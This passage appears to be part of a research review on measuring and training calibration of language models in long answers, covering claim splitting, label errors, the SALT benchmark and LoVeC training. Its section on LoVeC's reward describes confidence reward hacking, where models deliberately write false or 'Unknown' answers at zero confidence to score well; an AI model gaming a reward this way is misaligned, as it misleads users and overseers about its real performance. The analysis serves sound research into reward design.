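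The researchers also trained a small add-on for each of five base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The worse the add-on did, the worse the model's calibration tended to be. This check needs no labelled answers, so it could warn of poor calibration in fields that lack them.

Post-trained models, which are trained further to follow instructions or maximize rewards, were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between answers produced a version that was not. The theory covers training on example answers, which uses the same loss as a base model, but not training on preferences. Yu, Niu and colleagues suggest how rewards can cause overconfidence. If every wrong answer gets zero reward, a model receives no extra penalty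 for repeating the same wrong answer in every sample, and that answer then looks as certain as a correct one.

This makes the finding less encouraging, because most people use post-trained models. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report better results for these models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, averaging 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. Agreement on the final answer was well calibrated in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, while stated confidence and token-based scores were not.

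Part of the disagreement may come from how calibration is measured. Müller and colleagues' main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always 20 percentage points below its confidence. Still, their results show that confidence in a text's conclusion can be measured even when the text runs to thousands of tokens. They don't show whether the statements before the conclusion are calibrated.

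### How much agreement to expect from commercial models

With a limited number of samples, the share of answers that agree tends to overstate the model's confidence. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, because ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues call this the winner's curse. They correct for it by choosing the most common answer in one set of samples and measuring its share in another, which gives 50% on average in this example.

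The second method errs in the other direction, because the first set sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most probable one. Wang and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true calibration error as the number of samples grows, quickly when one answer is clearly the most probable and slowly when two are close in probability. The proof covers only sampling error. It takes the grouping of answers as given, and GPT-5.4 did that grouping in their experiments.

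They tested five commercial models on three sets of questions, with 50 samples per question. The table gives their results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with separate samples used to choose the answer and to score it.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
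| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 |

Agreement on separate samples had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. But its errors were still large, and on *Humanity's Last Exam* they ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer about 84% of the time but was right on 48% of the questions. A low ECE doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate. Wang and colleagues show that on some fairly close questions, the separate-sample method has a lower measured error only because its downward bias hides some of the model's overconfidence.

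*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same overconfidence in GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions. Its samples agreed 89% of the time on average, more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but their agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence of post-trained models can therefore be found despite the many wordings, but it is often too high.

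### Repairing the distribution of answers

A simple repair is to change the temperature, a number that controls how varied a model's samples are. At a temperature of 2, the model takes the square root of each next-token probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted a single temperature to labelled examples and tested whether it improved calibration over meanings.

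Lamb and colleagues tested three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven ways of computing confidence from samples. Overall, the fitted temperature gave better calibration and ranking than the fixed temperatures used in earlier studies. It also did better than two more flexible methods, one with separate constants for every token in the vocabulary and one that chose a new temperature at each position. They think the flexible methods use their extra flexibility to fit filler words, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

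Liu and Wu applied Platt scaling to claim scores, which left the claims in the same order. Changing the temperature changes the samples themselves, so it can improve ranking as well as calibration. For Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about a given passage, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.569 at a temperature of 1 to 0.780 at the fitted temperature. These were all short answers, though, and Lamb and colleagues say calibration is less well defined for texts that can be partly correct, such as summaries.

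Yu, Niu and colleagues instead change the distribution through training. Their reward favours correct answers that agree with the model's other samples and wrong answers that don't. Across four question sets, this cut the average ECE of a Qwen model from 0.259 to 0.111 with little change in accuracy. Other fixes use the base model's confidence, but differences in wording can limit them. *BaseCal* (2026) describes one that works only where the base and post-trained models would write the same next token, which is very rare in free-form answers.

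### Comparing a claim under two conditions

It is also possible to score one wording of a claim without sampling any others. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how probable the same sentence is after a prompt that describes factual statements and after one that describes non-factual statements. In simplified form:

evidence = log Pr(claim | factual) − log Pr(claim | non-factual)

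confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(evidence + prior)),

where the prior is the log odds that a claim is true before the model has scored it. The method averages the log probabilities over tokens, so that long claims don't get extreme scores.

Suppose a plainly worded claim has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token under the factual prompt and −2.3 under the other. A technical wording of the same claim might average −4.0 and −4.3. Its tokens are about seven times less probable on average, but the unusual words lower both averages equally, so the evidence is still the difference of 0.3. With even prior odds, the confidence is 0.57 for both wordings.

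Srey and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's error in each log probability and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If the errors have the same mean and spread and the prior is right, then

calibration error ≤ (σ / 2√2) × √(1 − ρ).

The calibration error here is a root mean square, so it isn't the same as ECE. With σ = 1, the bound is 0.35 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. Whether a model's errors are that strongly correlated is an empirical question.

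The researchers tested 12 pairs of base and post-trained models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on short true and false statements in eight languages. The new method had an average ECE of 0.115 and an average AUROC of 0.689. Asking whether the statement was true, with the probabilities of "True" and "False" rescaled to sum to 1, had a similar AUROC (0.694) but a worse ECE (0.206). The new method's Brier score was 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored.

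The prior is a bigger problem for a page of text. When the researchers changed the share of false statements but kept the prior at even odds, the ECE rose to as much as 0.4. Using the true share as the prior brought it as low as 0.04. Someone checking a biography rarely knows what share of its claims are false, and would often use the method to find out.

### Errors that grow with the text

These methods all treat an answer as a single item, but a model writing a page builds on its own earlier words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measures one effect of this. It defines a model as calibrated if its entropy while writing equals its log loss on human-written text, which is a measure of how badly it predicts that text.

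Base models are close to this at the start of a text, but their entropy per token rises as they generate more text, while their log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. The paper suggests that a model eventually writes something it rarely saw in training, continues it badly, and then has to build on the result.

More training data helps only slowly, because human text always contains more rare items. If the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k^s, the chance of producing a word seen only once in training falls as m^(1/s − 1), where m is the amount of data. For ordinary text, s is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls. For computer code, s is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth. In tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, error roughly followed this pattern, falling slowly for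 encyclopedia articles and stories and faster for code.

Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduce the entropy, but they also raise the log loss, which means the model covers less of what people might write. This complicates adjusting the temperature to calibrate short answers, because the temperature that calibrates them may differ from the one that keeps a long text coherent.

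The paper proves that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Its procedure makes a token less likely if choosing it would lead to an unusually uncertain continuation:

new probability ∝ exp[(1 + a) log(old probability) − a × expected entropy of the rest of the text].

If other models can predict that future entropy accurately, fitting the weight a at each position brings the entropy close to the log loss without raising the loss. The procedure runs in polynomial time but isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. For a text of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would be about 51 million predictors.

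Entropy calibration doesn't concern truth, but the growing error is a reason to doubt that a model calibrated on standalone questions will still be calibrated on the twentieth claim on a page, when it is working from its own text.

### From one answer to thirty claims

A collapsing function B can take a whole page as input, but its definition must specify what counts as the page's meaning. If B maps each biography to its full list of claims, 50 drafts will probably produce 50 different lists. Each list then gets a confidence of 0.02, and chance determines which one is picked as the most probable meaning.

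B could instead map each biography of the chemist to the year it says she left the company, or to "not mentioned". The meanings are then few enough to count, but the theory is no longer about the truth. For a trivia question, the reference text is the correct answer, so predicting the text is the same as being right. But predicting human biographies well means giving 1949 as often as human biographers do, and they may leave the year out for lack of space. This is another reason to distrust a raw count of supporting drafts as the probability that a claim is true.

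The results carry over best when someone turns each claim into a question with one short answer, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Even then, the theorem and the experiments concern the model's most probable answer to each question, but a page written in one pass also contains less probable ones. If the model answers 1949 four times in five and 1951 otherwise, about one in five of the biographies that give a year may say 1951. Calibration on the most probable answers doesn't determine how often the less probable ones are true, and a reader can't tell which claims those are.

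## Whether the result depends on how text is split and checked

Even with one short question for every claim, someone has to decide what the claims on a page are and which are true. Suppose the chemist's biography contains the sentence "Born in Leeds in March 1912, she studied chemistry in Manchester, joined a dye company in 1935 and left it in 1949." All of this is right except that she joined the company in 1937, not 1935.

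A coarse split gives four claims, about her birth, her studies, joining the company and leaving it. Three are true, so the accuracy is 75%. A finer split gives ten: that she was born in Leeds, that it was in March, that it was in 1912, that she studied chemistry, that she studied in Manchester, that she joined a company, that it made dyes, that she joined in 1935, that she left, and that she left in 1949. Nine of these are true, so the accuracy is 90%. If the model gave the sentence a confidence of 0.85 and that figure is applied to every claim, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points with four claims and underconfident by 5 with ten.

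Calibration depends on the split in this example only because the confidence stays the same while the claims change. A weather forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain today and a 10% chance of rain between two and three o'clock, and both forecasts can be calibrated. Similarly, a model can be 70% sure that the chemist joined a dye company in 1935 and 98% sure that she joined a company at all. If every claim gets its own confidence, the model can be calibrated under both splits. Anyone who reports a calibration score still has to say what counts as one claim.

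Splitting is still a problem because it affects how much each fact counts toward the score. If a text gets a year wrong, that error counts for a quarter of the score when the text is split into four claims, but only a tenth when it is split into ten. Splitters, which are usually language models, also make mistakes.

### The same biographies, split six ways

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* measured how much the splitting method affects accuracy scores. It used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models from 2023 or earlier, and computed the FActScore of the same text after splitting it with each of six methods.

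| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims supported by the sentence they came from | FActScore, all models | FActScore, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse added | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% | 56.1% |
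| Grammatical parse, rewritten as sentences | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Prompt with examples based on Russell's theory | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 51.1% |

The scores range from 24.1% to 35.3%, mostly because of one faulty method, the rewritten parse. It produced claims that nobody had made, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Without that method, the scores range from 33.0% to 35.3%. The methods with the fewest and the most claims both give an average of 33.0%, although one produced more than twice as many claims as the other.

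The effect on a single model can be larger. GPT-4's score varies by five points even when the faulty method is excluded, and that method moves GPT-4 from first place to third. The other five methods rank the 12 models in nearly the same order. A five-point difference matters little when comparing a good model with a bad one, but it is large for calibration, where the best raw scores on biographies had an ECE of 10% to 15%. If the confidences stayed the same, changing the splitter could account for a third or more of such an error.

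Some of the mistakes are easy to fix. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Splitters also often leave several facts in one claim, so *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) puts every claim through the splitter a second time.

Splitting text into claims also makes confidence scores more useful. When Bouchard and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, their confidence scores generally did worse. One likely reason is that many sentences are partly true and partly false, so no single score suits the whole sentence.

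### Smaller claims can be harder to check

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) took single facts that people had extracted from text by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, and merged them into claims containing two, four, eight or sixteen facts. They measured the certainty of several small checking models' verdicts. The claim size with the highest certainty varied by checker. For Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence, certainty was highest on single facts, while for a smaller model trained for fact-checking, it was highest on claims containing four.

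They also used different methods to split claims that each contained two facts, and counted a claim as true only if the checker accepted every piece. With Llama 3 8B and retrieved evidence, accuracy on the PerplexityAI claims was 49% after splitting with FActScore's prompt and 23% after splitting with the prompt based on Russell's theory. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* had rated the Russell prompt best because it extracted the most claims that the original sentences supported.

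The all-or-nothing rule probably explains part of this reversal. A checker that wrongly rejects one true piece in ten will accept a true claim 81% of the time if the claim is split into two pieces, but 53% of the time if it is split into six. A splitter that finds every detail therefore helps locate errors, but it can cause the checker to reject whole sentences that are true.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting, using the checker's certainty as the reward. This raised accuracy on the same PerplexityAI claims to 75%. On text by ChatGPT, it raised the checker's certainty but not its accuracy. In one of those tests, accuracy was 65%, compared with 89% after a simpler splitting method. Splitting text in ways that make the checker more certain therefore doesn't guarantee better labels.

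A sentence can also be false even when all its parts are true. Suppose the chemist won a prize in London in 1940 and gave a lecture in Paris in 1950, but a model writes that she won a prize in Paris in 1950. A checker that looks at each part alone may accept them all, because there is evidence that she won a prize, that she was in Paris and that she did something in 1950.

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how losing this context affects accuracy. They had models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, accuracy on a standard set of short claims fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Adding a second check of the evidence against the full claim brought it back up to 78.7%. Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the second check recovered about half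 of the loss. In the other two, splitting helped. Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid list of questions rather than splitting in general.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

FActScore's automated version closely matched the scores of human annotators, but they had also checked the claims only against Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had three annotators check 786 claims from biographies using the whole internet. FActScore agreed with the majority on only 70% of them. For example, it rejected a true claim about who directed a film because the Wikipedia page about one of the actors didn't name the director. A method that uses Google Search agreed with the annotators on 84% of claims, and one that tries Wikipedia first and then Google agreed on 89%.

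Even 89% leaves one label in nine wrong, which matters for calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a share r of the labels is wrong at random. Among claims with confidence p, the share labelled true is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

If the checker mislabels 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones (r = 0.1), a perfectly calibrated model's claims at 0.95 confidence appear to be true only 86% of the time, which makes the model look overconfident by nine points. At 0.5 confidence, the checker's errors cancel out. The more confident and accurate a model is, the more of its apparent overconfidence may come from the checker.

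Random label errors also lower ranking scores. Amit and colleagues show that if true and false claims are equally common, an error rate of r lowers an AUROC of A by about r(2A − 1). With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect score of 1 becomes 0.90, 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.50 doesn't change. Bad labels therefore make good and poor methods look more alike. At the same error rate, a measured AUROC of 0.83 could correspond to a true value of 0.91.

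Real label errors aren't random, though, and one-sided errors can reverse a comparison. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared models' stated confidences with corrected versions fitted to labelled answers. The labels came from exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference answer. On 141 short answers, the corrected versions chosen with these labels had a Brier score 0.239 better than the stated confidences, but 0.103 worse when people judged the same answers.

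Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. All its mistakes therefore favoured whichever rule was less confident. For two rules a and b,

change in (Brier score of a − Brier score of b) = −2 × average of (confidence of a − confidence of b) × (label − truth).

One correct answer had a stated confidence of 1.00 and a corrected confidence of 0.72. If the answer is labeled correct, the correction adds 0.08 to the squared error. If it is mislabeled as wrong, the correction appears to reduce the squared error by 0.48. The wrong label therefore changes the correction's measured effect by −0.56, which matches the formula, −2 × (−0.28) × (−1). When the two confidences are equal, the answer doesn't affect the comparison, even if its label is wrong.

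Anyone who corrects claim scores with labelled data runs the same risk, including Liu and Wu, whose labels came from a language model with access to Wikipedia. The reversal may be unusually large in this case. On a new set of questions, the chosen rule was worse than stated confidence by only 0.017 under human labels, which could be chance. Feng and colleagues built a better grader that looks up evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. Its average error on a new set of short answers was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best of eight existing graders.

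Some labels can't be corrected because there is no clear answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) had people re-examine 1,749 fact-checking examples and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous cases depended on how far a number could be rounded, and others on knowledge that the evidence didn't contain. These problems changed the ranking of the models being tested.

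### An audit of two recent models

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, show how much correctness labels matter when a model is usually right. In September 2026 they gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked by hand every answer the automatic grader had marked wrong. Four of the 14 DeepSeek answers marked wrong were correct, as were three of Sonnet's 12. In one case, the model correctly said that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, but the reference answer was ten.

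These corrections raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. After the researchers also removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries, accuracy was 90.9% for DeepSeek and 91.9% for Sonnet. DeepSeek's stated confidences then had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956, and Sonnet's had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. These scores are far better than those for stated confidences in most of the older studies, though the questions were fairly easy and each model made fewer than ten errors. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers the grader accepted are still in the data.

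The results also depended on how confidence was measured. Using agreement with three more answers as the measure gave AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because some wrong answers came up every time. Rewording the request for a stated confidence, with the answer unchanged, moved that confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The prompt's wording therefore also affects the measurement, although here it mattered less than the choice between stated confidence and agreement.

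The audit also included a small test on biographies. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Sonnet, which couldn't see the confidences, compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 of them as contradicted. The researchers overturned 15 of these verdicts. In the final labels, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five, and didn't settle the other 12.

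The average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the five contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90. The AUROC of 0.884 suggests that confidence helped distinguish supported claims from contradicted ones, but five contradicted claims are too few to be sure.

Whether DeepSeek was overconfident depends on how the 12 unsettled claims are counted. Without them, 94% of the claims were true and the average confidence was 91%, so the model was slightly underconfident. FActScore's rule counts unsupported claims as errors, which would lower the accuracy to 83%. If the unsettled claims had a similar average confidence, the model would then be overconfident by about eight points. A fuller source would settle some of these claims, but until then a study should report the result both ways.

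### Long answers with exact labels

Doing without splitters and checkers is a direct way to find out how much they distort the results. SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), the benchmark that Amit and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, uses neither. A program works out the one correct output of each task in advance.

| Task | What the model has to write | Units in the test |
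|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 8,618 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 8,410 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA string, with A and T swapped and C and G swapped | 28,972 |
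| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |

A unit is the smallest part of an answer that has meaning on its own, such as one number in a matrix. The researchers also scored whole lines, such as a row of the matrix. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position in the correct answer. They tested 55 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and computed confidence mainly from the token probabilities within each unit. Token probabilities worked better than asking the models how confident they were.

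Calibration was fairly stable across unit sizes, and on average slightly better for single units than for lines. But the researchers measured it after correcting the scores with labelled examples. Their most successful correction replaces each score with the share of correct units among training examples with similar scores. The stability therefore mainly shows that such a correction works for both large and small units.

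Without a correction, calibration got worse as an answer went on. The ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. But the correction that gave the lowest ECE made the ranking worse.

Ranking within a single answer was poor, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70 for single units in many models. A program produced the labels, so poor judging can't explain this. The biography studies had better results partly because they pool claims about many people.

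Exact answers remove the need for a judge, but the researchers still had to choose a rule for matching units, and that rule may explain some of the weakness. If the correct list is "red, blue, green, black" and the model writes "red, green, black", SALT marks both "green" and "black" as wrong because they are in the wrong positions. The model may have been justifiably confident that both words were in the passage. Aligning the lists before scoring raised accuracy, especially on the logic task. The researchers kept the strict rule because position matters in a matrix or a proof, but they acknowledge that it may contribute to the poor ranking.

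SALT also tested whether reasoning helps. It compared models trained to reason with ordinary versions of the same size and design, and separately had the ordinary versions reason before answering. Reasoning improved accuracy and ECE but worsened ranking, though the paper is less clear about how much. The main text reports a relative fall in AUROC of 23.3%, while an appendix gives medians of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models that reason first, and 12% for reasoning models also prompted to reason.

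Reasoning models had better ECE only because they were more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, they were no better calibrated than ordinary models. Higher accuracy may also explain their worse ranking. If reasoning removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones look more like right answers and are harder to separate from them, even if the model's judgment hasn't changed. Whatever the cause, a reader looking for errors in a more accurate answer will get less help from the confidence scores.

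### Whether one error causes another

The chance that a thirty-claim page is entirely correct depends on whether its errors are independent. Errors in SALT's answers don't seem to be independent. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. That could just mean that hard problems produce many errors, so Amit and colleagues ran an experiment.

They used the DNA task, where each unit depends only on the matching part of the input. They took answers models had already written, replaced some correct units with wrong ones or some wrong units with correct ones, and had the same model write a later unit again. The changes shouldn't have mattered, because the input still determined the right answer.

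On average, adding errors earlier in an answer lowered the chance that a later unit was correct by 23 percentage points, and fixing errors raised it by 12. The accuracy of the whole earlier answer had about twice as much effect as the accuracy of the last ten units. Even when earlier accuracy was the same, models did worse later in an answer, though nearly all of that decline came within the first 67 units. The decline is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't vary length experimentally.

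Earlier errors can cause later ones even when the facts are unrelated, possibly because a model trained to continue text continues error-filled text with more errors. A confidence computed for a claim in isolation may miss this effect.

Prose seems to behave differently. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, changed the facts in the first sentence (for example, Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943), and had the model continue from there. Accuracy in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, as intended. But accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, in the rest of the biography.

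A wrong birthday may be too weak a test, because it has little bearing on which films someone made. Confusing the actor with another person of the same name would probably cause more errors. But Zhao and colleagues also looked at errors GPT-4o made on its own, and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between adjacent claims and almost none between claims further apart.

These correlations compare each claim with the average for its own biography, so they leave out differences between people, which can have a larger effect on how much the number of errors varies from page to page. Suppose 10% of all claims are wrong and every page has thirty claims. If errors are independent, a page has three errors on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims raises the standard deviation to only 1.8. But if half the pages are about well-known people and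 have no errors, while the other half are about obscure people and have 20% of their claims wrong, the standard deviation is 3.4.

A model that can identify the topics it is less accurate on could account for most of these differences by lowering its confidence on the whole page. Errors that spread from one claim to the next are harder to handle because the model has to adjust its confidence as the text develops.

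### Whether matrices and DNA say anything about prose

The obvious objection to SALT is that producing a DNA string is unlike writing a biography. SALT's tasks test whether a model can calculate, copy and keep its place, while a biography mostly tests what the model remembers. SALT also removes the freedom that makes prose difficult, because the model can't leave out a number it is unsure of, give a rough figure, or write "probably".

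Amit and colleagues reply that models that do well on SALT also do well on established benchmarks. The rank correlation is 0.85 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.84 with MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. But those figures compare accuracy, and when they compared which confidence scores worked best, SALT's results carried over moderately to contest mathematics and only weakly to MMLU-Pro, the closer of the two to factual knowledge. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is another reason for caution, because early errors had large effects on DNA strings and almost none on biographies.

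SALT also didn't test the method of counting how many other drafts support a claim, which has been one of the best for prose. Its poor rankings come mostly from token probabilities, so they don't show that every method would fail within a single biography.

SALT is more useful as a test of the claim that long-form calibration has no meaning apart from the measuring method. It shows that once the units and the right answers are fixed, a long text has a definite calibration error that anyone can reproduce. Even with exact labels, though, token probabilities were poorly calibrated towards the end of an answer and bad at picking out individual errors. For prose, the practical course is to compare methods on the same claims and labels, have people check a sample of both, and report how much the result changes with another splitter or checker, since a two-point difference between methods means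 little if changing the splitter moves the score by five.

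## Whether a model can learn calibration while choosing its own words

According to the argument from free text, even if researchers can measure the calibration of a finished page, they can't train a model to write calibrated text, because rewarding calibration might change what the model writes without improving its judgment. Band and colleagues' reader-based training is some evidence against this, but it scored only the part of each paragraph that answered a trivia question. Two methods published in 2026 make the model give a numerical confidence for everything it states.

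### A confidence after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two open models from 2024, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. When asked about stiff person syndrome, one trained model called it a rare autoimmune disorder and gave that sentence an 8. It also wrote, falsely, that antibiotics treat the underlying bacterial infection, and gave that sentence a 2. The answer still contains the false sentence, but the low score warns the reader. But these warnings aren't reliable. In an answer about a US Supreme Court decision, a false sentence about a panel of scientific advisers got an 8.

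The training works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on example answers so that it learns the format.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, with a number after every sentence.
3. A checker reads each sentence alongside web search results and rates how factual it is, also from 0 to 10. The checker is a frozen copy of the original model, because using GPT-4o during training would cost too much.
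4. A log score compares each confidence with the checker's rating.
5. An algorithm called GRPO makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Each sentence and its number share one reward, so the model can improve by changing either.

A variant uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, but the better one has the checker's ratings as its confidences and the worse one has random wrong numbers. GPT-4o was the checker for this variant.

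### What the reward pays for

Let p be the stated confidence divided by ten, and let y be 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The code that Zhang and colleagues print amounts to

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

reward = [10 × (1 − L / 6.91)]^1.5 + 1.5y,

where a negative bracket stays negative after the power.

Suppose the model writes that the chemist left her company in 1951, when she really left in 1949. With a confidence of 9, L is 2.30 and the reward is 17.2. With a confidence of 3, L is 0.36 and the reward is 29.2. With a confidence of 10, the reward falls to −31.6, because the code treats 10 as 0.999999. For a true sentence, the reward is 32.4 at a confidence of 9 and 33.1 at 10. Choosing 10 over 9 therefore raises the expected reward only if the sentence is more than about 98.5% likely to be true.

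The power of 1.5 makes good and bad answers easier to tell apart, but it also makes the reward a slightly improper scoring rule. For a sentence with an 80% chance of being true, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 82%. That still rounds to 8 on a whole-number scale, so the distortion hardly matters.

A bigger problem is that the model can get a high reward by deliberately writing a sentence that is certain to be false and marking its confidence as 0. That earns 31.6, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being true, marked 5, earns 27.7 on average. By this arithmetic, an honest attempt has to be about 95% likely to be true before it earns a higher reward than a deliberate falsehood.

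*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it happens in practice, at least with short answers. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the log or Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets, including one where training for correctness alone had given 66%. Some of the trained models just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

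The Brier score shows why. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports p honestly, its expected score is −p(1 − p). That is zero for a certain truth, but also for a certain falsehood, and it is worst for a real attempt at a hard question. Adding one point for a correct answer changes the expected score to

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the model always gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. With this reward the Qwen model kept an accuracy of 65% on the same question set. The size of the bonus matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected score is 2p² − p, which is below zero whenever p is less than one half, and a deliberate error pays better again. In the experiments, that version lost the most accuracy, relatively, on the hardest questions of a set where some of the evidence was missing.

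LoVeC's bonus of 1.5 points is too small to rule out this loophole, but the trained models didn't exploit it. On held-out prompts, Llama's answers averaged 134 words before GRPO training and 131 after, while their average factuality went from 0.72 to 0.73. The DPO version's answers averaged 134 words, with a factuality of 0.74. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each version and found no repeated loops or templates. The GRPO method they describe includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have kept the text from changing much. Longer training could still lead a model to exploit the loophole.

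The paper also mentions a reward for informativeness, but the printed code contains only the correctness bonus and a 30-point penalty for a missing or invalid confidence. Nothing in the code directly rewards detail, so the stable length is a result of the training rather than a requirement of the reward.

### Fixed text and free text

Zhang and colleagues tested each trained model on fixed text and on free text. On fixed text, the model reads an answer that the original model wrote and chooses only the confidences. On free text, it chooses both the sentences and the confidences. If choosing its own words harms a model's calibration, calibration error should be larger on free text.

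The table gives the calibration error in percent, measured with Huang and colleagues' ECE-M, which allows for sentences that are partly true. WildHallu covers things users asked chatbots about, and the models trained on a different part of it from the one used for testing. They didn't train on the biographies or on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. LUQ is an earlier method that compares each answer with other sampled answers.

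| Model and method | WildHallu: fixed, free | Biographies: fixed, free | PopQA: fixed, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRPO | 2.5, 8.2 | 4.2, 11.1 | 6.2, 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 5.0, 5.4 | 7.3, 6.1 | 1.7, 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, LUQ | 21.5 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRPO | 5.6, 4.6 | 11.1, 3.7 | 18.1, 8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 1.3, 2.2 | 7.3, 4.2 | 13.2, 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LUQ | 16.3 | 15.5 | 15.1 |

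Free text had the lower error in seven of the 12 comparisons, and its average error was 6.0%, compared with 7.0% for fixed text. In the top row, the error on WildHallu and biographies was more than twice as high on free text as on fixed text. The DPO version of the same model showed little or no such gap, and Gemma's error on biographies was lower on free text.

Free wording could still make calibration harder without this comparison showing it, because the two tests use different sentences. A trained model may write sentences whose truth it can judge more easily, which would hide the added difficulty. The checks on length and accuracy covered only Llama on WildHallu, so they can't rule this out for Gemma. Still, the free-text errors did not stay near those of the untrained methods, as they should have if free wording made calibration untrainable.

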